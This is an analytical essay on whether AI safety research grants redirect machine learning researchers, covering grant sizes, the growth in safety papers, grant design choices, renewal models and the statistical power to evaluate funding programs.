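Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect $4 million in funding before changing research direction by 30%. Most AI safety grants are much smaller than that.

| Program | Size of award | Share of $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $180,000 for a typical three-year project | 4.5% |
| Alignment Project | About $600,000 on average | 15% |
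| NSF's safety program, first round | About $1 million on average | 25% |
| OpenAI's Superalignment grants | $2 million at most | 50% |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $5 million at the top of the typical range | 125% |

Even these percentages are too high, because the $4 million is an expected amount and an applicant may not win a grant. At the Alignment Project's average odds, an applicant's expected award is about £34,000 ($45,000), roughly 1% of Myers's $4 million. For a strong candidate with a one-in-four chance, the expected award is about $150,000, still less than 4%.

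If machine learning researchers were like Myers's typical scientist, hardly anyone from a distant field should have applied. But economists and a string theorist applied and won. Perhaps moving was easier for them because they could keep their methods. They may also have wanted to work on AI already, as Bergemann's and Silverstein's earlier papers suggest. Or the $4 million estimate may be too high even for biomedical scientists, some of whom also moved a long way for ordinary grants. The comparison fits all three explanations, so it can't show that safety grants are cheap for what they achieve.

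The units don't match well either. Myers's 30% is a distance between biomedical texts, and nobody knows what distance between machine learning papers would be equivalent. Myers also measured grants by their first-year direct costs, which exclude university overhead, while the AI safety awards are totals for the whole project. And $600,000 may pay for most of a theorist's project but only a small part of a laboratory's.

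The comparison suggests that a typical safety grant is too small to attract people who have little interest in the subject and would have to give up much of their expertise. To estimate how much money it would take to redirect machine learning researchers, an evaluator would need many funding calls with different budgets and topics, as Myers had, along with a list of the researchers who could have applied and didn't. AI safety funders have issued too few calls to make such an estimate.

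### Why there are so many more safety papers

Safety research has grown while these programs have operated, but that alone doesn't show that the programs caused the growth. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper that the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences have accepted since 2019. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. Silva's data on ten conferences show a similar rise, from 34 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025.

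Little of the increase in safety papers comes from the growth of machine learning as a whole. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the number of papers at five leading AI conferences rose tenfold between 2014 and 2024. But if safety's share of papers at the conferences Silva studied had stayed at its 2020 level, those conferences would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025 instead of 1,282.

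The totals depend heavily on how AI safety is defined. *AI safety*, from ETO, an observatory that tracks research on emerging technology, uses a much broader definition than the two conference counts and covers far more publications. It lists 11,829 articles with at least one US author between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The conference counts each found fewer than 2,500.

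The way safety work is defined can also make it appear to grow. Both conference counts used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, so a group can get an existing project counted as safety work by rewriting its abstract. Silva counted work on securing "highly capable systems" as safety but put the robustness of narrower models in a separate class. A robustness group that switched from image classifiers to language models might therefore enter the safety count without leaving its specialty. Its research would have changed, but less than a reader would infer from the count.

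To see how much of the growth is connected with safety funders, the three-conference analysis searched author affiliations and acknowledgments for a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. It found a connection for 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 and for 150 of the 954 it could check in 2026. Papers without a known connection therefore rose from 4 to 804, accounting for about 85% of the increase in safety papers. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers over the whole period (roughly 5%). The next most common philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and FLI, appear in 10 and 8.

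Grants could have had less effect than these figures suggest, because some of the acknowledged papers would have appeared anyway and many of the connections are jobs or fellowships. They could also have had more effect, because the search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations and wouldn't count a funder that wasn't on the list. It also can't detect a professor who took up safety after losing a competition, or a student who learned the subject on a grant and now publishes without one. A supporter of field-building would see the 804 papers as its greatest success, since outsiders now do safety work without money from safety funders, while a skeptic would say those researchers took it up for other reasons.

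Better models are probably the most important of those reasons. *AI Safety for Everyone (2025)*, a review of the safety literature, attributes some of the growth since 2016 to the development and use of deep learning, but doesn't test this assumption. The topics studied support this explanation, since researchers couldn't have done much red-teaming of chatbots (trying to provoke bad behavior) before capable chatbots existed. Better models also gave researchers with no interest in catastrophe a practical reason to improve the models' behavior.

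In ETO's data, safety articles increased by 66% in the United States between 2019 and 2024, compared with 365% in China and 1,481% in India. Most of the best-known safety grant programs are American or British, and NSF's was open only to US institutions, so something else must explain much of the growth in China and India. However, both countries started from a lower level and were publishing more AI research of every kind.

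Companies contributed directly by hiring safety researchers. Google DeepMind has authors on 107 of the papers in the three-conference analysis, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, these make up at most about 10% of the total. Hiring may have mattered more through its effect on students, who could see that a safety paper might lead to a well-paid job. A student who brings a safety project to her professor can change the direction of a group that never applied for a safety grant.

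Public alarm is harder to separate from the other causes because it rose at the same time. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for treating the risk as a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of US voters polled two months later agreed with the statement. Safety's share of conference papers rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, but GPT-4 had also appeared in March 2023, and companies were expanding their safety teams. Alarm may also have encouraged governments and foundations to offer more grants, in which case some of the money resulted from the same events that drew researchers in.

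The dates rule out a few explanations. OpenAI announced its Superalignment grants in December 2023, too late to have funded much of the work published in 2024. The Alignment Project announced its first winners in February 2026, so its grants can hardly have affected the papers counted so far. The latest wave of concern can hardly have affected them either, since it reached the center of public debate in September 2026. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, traces it to a series of incidents and warnings from researchers. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that by October eight in ten US adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. If alarm moves researchers toward safety work, the effect should appear in papers published in 2027.

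This growth makes each new grant harder to evaluate. In 2019, when about 0.3% of papers were on safety, a professor who took up the subject after winning a grant probably would not have done so without it. By 2026 the share was about 8%, and many of her colleagues were taking up the subject without a grant. A funder that only counted its winners' new safety papers would look more successful every year, even if its grants redirected nobody.

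## Designing grants that change what researchers study

A funder that wants to redirect researchers, and not just pay for work they would have done anyway, can vary whom it pays, how it words the call for proposals, the size and length of its grants, which costs they cover and how it picks winners. Most of the evidence on these choices again comes from other fields.

### Whom to pay

An established researcher already has a group and can start at once, but she has an old subject to return to. A student has less to give up, but a funder that prefers students needs to know whether more money for a topic increases the number of students working on it.

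In *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025) examined whether funding changes what US energy researchers study. They compared the Department of Energy's research budget for each technology, such as solar power or nuclear fission, with the number of doctoral dissertations on it. Because the department requests more money for technologies that look promising, and these attract students anyway, Dugoua and colleagues looked at how far Congress departed from the requests. Some of these departures have little to do with the science. For example, a senator may want to protect a laboratory in his state, or a change in the defense budget may affect all other spending.

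They predicted each technology's budget from the request, the year, the technology and the party in power, and treated the part they couldn't predict as luck. Some technologies had systematically larger windfalls than others, so they also shuffled the windfalls at random many times to calculate what each technology would normally receive, and counted only the deviation from that. They then estimated β in

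log(dissertations) = β × log(accumulated funding) + other factors.

Their preliminary estimate of β is about 0.2 to 0.4, which means that a 10% increase in funding produced about 2% to 4% more dissertations. Each additional dissertation cost $3 million to $6 million, partly because the money also bought equipment and research, and because only 40% to 60% of the department's research funding goes to universities. This figure isn't comparable with Myers's $4 million, which is the price of getting a trained researcher to partly change what they study. More usefully, the results suggest that students respond to money, though less than proportionally.

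The study's measure is also vulnerable to relabeling, because Dugoua and colleagues counted a dissertation as energy research if its title or abstract contained certain terms. A chemistry student might be counted just for mentioning batteries. In a test on patents, the terms matched only 36% of those officially coded as energy, and 38% of the patents they matched were about something else.

The main argument against relying on students is that they take years to train. A US doctorate often takes five or six years, so a student who starts in fall 2027 might finish in 2032 or 2033. That is too late for a funder who expects AI to automate most AI research before then. But many machine learning students publish within their first two or three years, so the delay matters most if the funder wants new group leaders.

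The pivot penalty is a reason not to pay students or newcomers. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) reaches a similar result and cites an earlier conclusion that the most effective way to promote a topic is to support people already working on it. A funder that wants as many good safety papers as possible next year should probably follow this advice. The advice is less helpful to a funder that wants to bring people into the field, since specialists don't need redirecting. Money may also influence newcomers less. Dugoua and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that new inventors responded less strongly than those already working on clean technology.

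Much of a professor's grant pays for students, so the choice between funding the professor and funding the student often affects who controls the money more than who does the work. A professor who holds the grant can move the student to image classifiers when it ends, while a student with a fellowship can take the topic to another group. Fellowships for students in groups whose leaders are new to safety are a promising option, because the professors could learn the subject by supervising it. ARPA-E's results suggest that a program can also directly recruit established researchers who are new to a field, although selection may explain part of its success.

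### Writing the call and helping applicants

A call for applications can invite newcomers but still discourage them with its requirements and deadline. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, welcomed applications from everyone, including people "just beginning to explore" the research areas. But the first form asked for the team's five most relevant previous outputs, and reviewers looked for a suitable track record. A well-known economist could list five papers on incentives and explain their relevance, but a less confident newcomer might conclude that the invitation wasn't meant for her. Applications were open from July 30 to September 10, 2025, which also gave her only six weeks, in summer, to find a question and collaborators.

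The funder could publish its questions several months before the deadline and ask newcomers to show skill in any field, but reviewers would find such applicants harder to judge. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) uses a model by Adda and Ottaviani to explain how reviewers' accuracy affects who applies. Suppose a proposal is worth writing only if it has at least a 10% chance of winning. The author of a weak project might not apply if accurate reviewers would give her a 5% chance, but would apply if erratic reviewing raised it to 15%. A funder that relaxes its requirements may therefore attract weaker applicants as well as newcomers.

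More reviewers would help. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* describes a trial by the British government's research funding body in which agreement among reviewers rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The funder also must decide how much to help applicants before choosing among them. Mancuso and Broström note that a rejected applicant may carry out a smaller version of her project without the money. If so, the four weeks of advice the Alignment Project gave its finalists might have influenced the 41 it rejected as well as the 60 it funded.

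This advice takes up applicants' time. Carnehl and colleagues cite a survey in which astronomers spent an average of 116 hours on one application. If the 41 rejected finalists each spent that long, they spent about 4,800 hours in total, roughly two and a half years of full-time work. That would be a reasonable amount of time to spend introducing them to alignment if ten of them later worked on it, but a waste if none did.

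Advice can also teach applicants to relabel their existing work as safety research. An adviser who shows an applicant how to argue that her project reduces risk will improve the argument even if the project stays the same. The funder could check for this by comparing the experiments in her first statement with those in her final proposal. If only the introduction changed, the advice probably didn't redirect her research.

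Applicants can also learn from reviewing each other's proposals. In the British trial, which used this method, 84% of applicants surveyed agreed that it had expanded their knowledge of the field. It could give rejected newcomers a broad view of alignment research at little cost to the funder. The trial also reached decisions 53% to 65% faster than typical calls. The risk is that applicants mark down their rivals. To prevent this, Carnehl and colleagues suggest splitting applicants into two groups, each with its own money, and having each group review only the other's proposals, so that nobody can improve their own chances by reviewing unfairly.

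### Size, length and renewal

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked 4,175 US professors what they would do with an unexpected grant they could spend on any research. Each professor considered a grant of random size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and random length, from two to ten years. They picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five. The last two columns of this table convert the estimates into the effect of doubling the money or the time, in percentage points.

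| Change | Professors who chose it | Effect of twice the money | Effect of twice the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| Take more risks | 53% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Work faster | 36% | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Start less related projects | 33% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Be more accurate | 17% | −0.2 | +1.2 |

Only a third of the professors said they would use the money to move away from their current work, and doubling the amount hardly changed that. If anything, larger grants led professors to favor existing projects, though the fall in less related projects could be due to chance, given the number of effects Myers and Tham tested. Myers and Tham suggest that new projects need scarce inputs, such as a suitable postdoctoral researcher, so a professor can try something new with a small sum but can't easily spend a large one on it.

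If this is right, ten grants of $200,000 might lead to more exploration than one of $2 million. This is consistent with Myers's finding that bigger budgets attract more distant applicants, since that finding concerns who applies and the survey concerns what people do once they have the money. But grants can also be too small. The Future of Life Institute's awards of about $60,000 a year would barely have supported a student.

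Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks. Doubling the length raised the share who would take risks by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones, who may have to show results before a long grant ends. A young professor moving into safety might therefore benefit more from a promise that her university will wait for results than from two more years of funding.

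Myers and Tham also asked what amount would make a longer grant just as attractive as a shorter one. Their estimates imply that professors value a grant roughly as

value = A^0.77 × D^0.23,

where A is the amount and D is the number of years. On this formula, $800,000 over three years is worth about the same as $650,000 over six. A typical professor would therefore give up only about $50,000 for each extra year. A longer grant won't do much to attract her, but a funder can let her spend the same total more slowly at little cost to itself, which would give her time to learn a new subject. This helps only if the yearly amount still covers a student.

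The choices were hypothetical, and only about 3% of invited professors completed the survey. The grant also had no set topic, so the answers don't show how professors would respond to a call for AI safety research.

Renewal gives a funder more influence because it can make later money depend on earlier work. Carnehl and colleagues present a model of this by Maurer and Scotchmer, which applies fairly well to redirection. Suppose a grant is worth v to a researcher, and doing the promised safety work costs her k, because she would rather use the money to continue her old research. The funder renews the grant only if she did the work. If p is the chance that she has a fundable idea in each later grant period, and d is how much she discounts rewards one period away, she keeps her promise when

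p ≥ d × k / (v − k).

If v is 10, d is 0.3 and k is 4, she needs at least a 20% chance of having a fundable idea in each later period. If k is 8, she needs a 120% chance, which is impossible, so no promise of renewal would be enough. Newcomers probably have a higher k than specialists, because they give up more of their old work, and a lower p, because they know less about what might succeed. Renewal may therefore work least well on the people a funder most wants to keep, unless the funder sets aside some renewals for them.

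The model also assumes that the funder will keep offering grants. Recipients of Alignment Project grants have little reason to count on renewal, since UK AISI doesn't expect to run a similar program in 2026.

The funder's criteria for renewing a grant matter. Carnehl and colleagues discuss another model, by Manso, in which a funder that wants people to take risks has to tolerate early failure. If the funder counts papers after one year, a newcomer will be tempted to submit a safe paper on her old topic. The funder would do better to check whether she has hired the student and run the first experiments.

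### Paying for the move itself

A funder could pay for a year of preparation before expecting any results. The grant could cover release from teaching, a visit to a safety group, and computing for experiments that may fail. The Alzheimer's supplements are perhaps the closest existing model, but they were meant to extend scientists' current projects, not to give them time to learn a new field.

Professors don't seem to want much grant money for their own training. Myers and Tham asked them how they would divide the hypothetical grant, and on average the professors assigned about 8% to training themselves, 34% to other people's salaries, and 21% to equipment, data and supplies. These percentages are rough, because the professors answered only "none", "some" or "a lot" for each item. Most also planned to continue their current work, and someone changing fields might need more training. Still,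 the answers suggest that a group leader explores a new area largely through the people she hires. A year's salary for a postdoc who already knows AI safety might therefore help her more than a year of reading.

A funder making transition grants would find it hard to tell slow preparation from none. The grants would also appeal to people who had already decided to move, though funding them would waste less money than it would with full grants. Suppose a funder makes 20 transition grants of $100,000, eight recipients go on to do safety research, and five of those would have done so anyway. It has spent $2 million to redirect three people, or about $670,000 each. If it had instead made full grants of $600,000, and one in four redirected somebody, each redirected researcher would have cost $2.4 million. These numbers are invented, and the transition grants would look much worse if only one recipient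 moved because of them. The funder would still have to pay for the research itself, but it could wait to offer larger grants until it knew who had made a serious start.

### Asking for work that would not otherwise happen

UK AISI's Challenge Fund asks for proposals that depend on its money. This is hard to check, and asking applicants directly may favor dishonest ones over those who admit they would do the work anyway. The Alignment Project's first-stage criteria don't mention whether the work depends on the grant.

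A proposal that fits a funder's call is also becoming weaker evidence of what the applicant intends to study, because applicants can now have a language model rewrite an old project in the funder's terms within minutes. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (2026) found that wording typical of language models has become more common in funded grants since ChatGPT appeared. At NSF, computer and information science was among the areas with the largest increases. The study doesn't show that anyone misrepresented their plans.

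A funder would learn more by asking what the group will stop doing. A laboratory of six people can't add a three-year project unless it hires somebody or drops something else. The funder could ask for a list of current projects, each student's thesis topic and any other applications for the same work, and then how the list would change with and without the grant. An applicant could still lie, but would have to invent a consistent story about particular people.

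Checking every answer would be expensive. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Ben-Porath and coauthors in which a funder with one grant to give asks applicants to rate their own merit and checks only the highest claim, provided it passes a set threshold. If the claim is false, that applicant gets nothing. Applicants therefore gain nothing by exaggerating, because anyone who exaggerates enough to come first will be checked. An AI safety funder could likewise check only the proposals it is about to fund, interviewing the students or asking to see existing drafts to find out whether the work would happen without the grant.

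The model assumes that a check reveals the truth, which is optimistic here. A professor's plans may exist only in her head, and she may not know herself what she would do without the money. Some evidence appears later, such as when a group releases a finished paper on its funded project a month after the grant starts, which means it almost certainly began the work before the grant. The funder could take this into account when the group applies again, as long as it announces the rule in advance. Otherwise the funder would discourage researchers from gathering preliminary results, which reviewers usually want to see.

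A more serious difficulty is that additionality and quality can conflict. The project most clearly dependent on one funder may be one that every other funder sensibly rejected, whereas an excellent researcher can usually find money somewhere. A funder that gave additionality too much weight would fund weak projects. It makes more sense to identify the good proposals first, then use additionality to choose among them.

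### How a funder could find out whether its grants work

The Alignment Project requires a final report on whether each project achieved its planned results. To judge whether its grants led to work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, the funder would also need to know what applicants studied beforehand and what the rejected ones did afterward.

The Alignment Project asked all its applicants for a link to a research profile, such as a Google Scholar page, so an evaluator could trace the publications of most of the roughly 800 applicants. The evaluator should record their earlier topics before the results come out and decide in advance how to measure a change in topic. RoRI points out that publications don't capture some effects of targeted programs, such as patents and contracts. In AI safety, they would also leave out much of the software and advice that researchers provide.

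Rejected applicants are an imperfect comparison group, because the qualities that impressed reviewers might also predict who would have moved into safety anyway. The funder can avoid this problem by drawing lots among proposals that reviewers rate about equally. With 101 finalists and 60 grants, for example, it might fund the best 40, reject the weakest 21 and draw lots for the other 20 grants among the 40 in the middle. Any consistent difference that later appeared between the 20 lottery winners and the 20 losers would be due to the grant.

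The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, already awards its Small Research Grants by lottery among the applications that its fellows judge to meet a quality threshold. It introduced the lottery for simplicity and transparency, and to reduce the burden on assessors.

Lotteries can save reviewers' time and discourage exaggeration, according to Carnehl and colleagues, but they can also attract weaker applicants and give good ones less reason to improve their proposals. The UK Metascience Unit ran trials and simulations of lotteries near the funding cutoff and concluded that there was too little evidence to call them highly effective. That conclusion concerns lotteries as a way to allocate money, whereas an evaluator wants one because it makes the funded and unfunded groups comparable. If reviewers agree as little as the groups of three in the British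 trial did, the funder also loses little by leaving the closest decisions to chance.

The harder problem is the number of researchers. UK AISI's first round left 60 funded and 41 rejected finalists. Suppose an evaluator scores how similar each finalist's later papers are to the topic of the call and compares the two groups. She uses the usual 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The smallest difference she can expect to detect, in standard deviations, is

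2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/41) × √(1 − r²).

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% level, and 0.84, from the 80% chance. The two fractions reflect the group sizes, and r is the correlation between the finalists' earlier and later similarity to the topic. If she ignores the earlier papers, r is effectively zero and the answer is about 0.57. An effect that large would move a researcher from the middle of the ranking to about the 72nd percentile.

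Earlier papers help because they account for many of the differences among researchers that are unrelated to the grant. If r is 0.9, the last term is about 0.44 and the smallest detectable difference falls to 0.25. A correlation of 0.9 means that the researchers closest to the topic before the call are mostly still closest afterward. That might be too optimistic for a program that recruits newcomers, since some may move a long way and others not at all. With a correlation of 0.7, the smallest detectable difference is 0.41.

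| Groups compared | Later papers only | Allowing for earlier papers (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 funded and 41 rejected finalists | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 20 winners and 20 losers of a lottery | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 240 funded and 164 rejected finalists, from four rounds | 0.28 | 0.12 |

In Sweden, applicants moved toward the calls by about 0.12 standard deviations more than similar non-applicants. If an Alignment Project grant had an effect of that size, an evaluator studying one round would detect it only about 27% of the time, even with a correlation of 0.9, and about 9% of the time without the earlier papers. She would most likely find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the grants had done nothing. A significant estimate would probably exaggerate the effect, because it would have to be at least about 0.17.

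Even 0.12 may be too high an expectation, because the Swedish figure includes any effect of applying, while all 101 Alignment Project finalists applied and had help with their proposals. To measure the effect of that help, the evaluator would have to compare the 41 rejected finalists with the roughly 700 people rejected at the first stage, who were probably weaker applicants. A fairer test would offer the help at random to some applicants near the shortlist cutoff.

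One round could still detect large effects. With a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error would be about 0.17 in either direction, so an estimate near zero would rule out the kind of shift a funder might hope to see among newcomers. To detect smaller effects, funders would need to combine about four rounds of this size, or around ten if they relied only on lotteries with 40 people each. No second round of the Alignment Project is in sight, so several funders would probably have to measure topics in the same way and share data on the people they reject. They would have to ask applicants for permission on the first form, because few people will agree to years of follow-up after being rejected.
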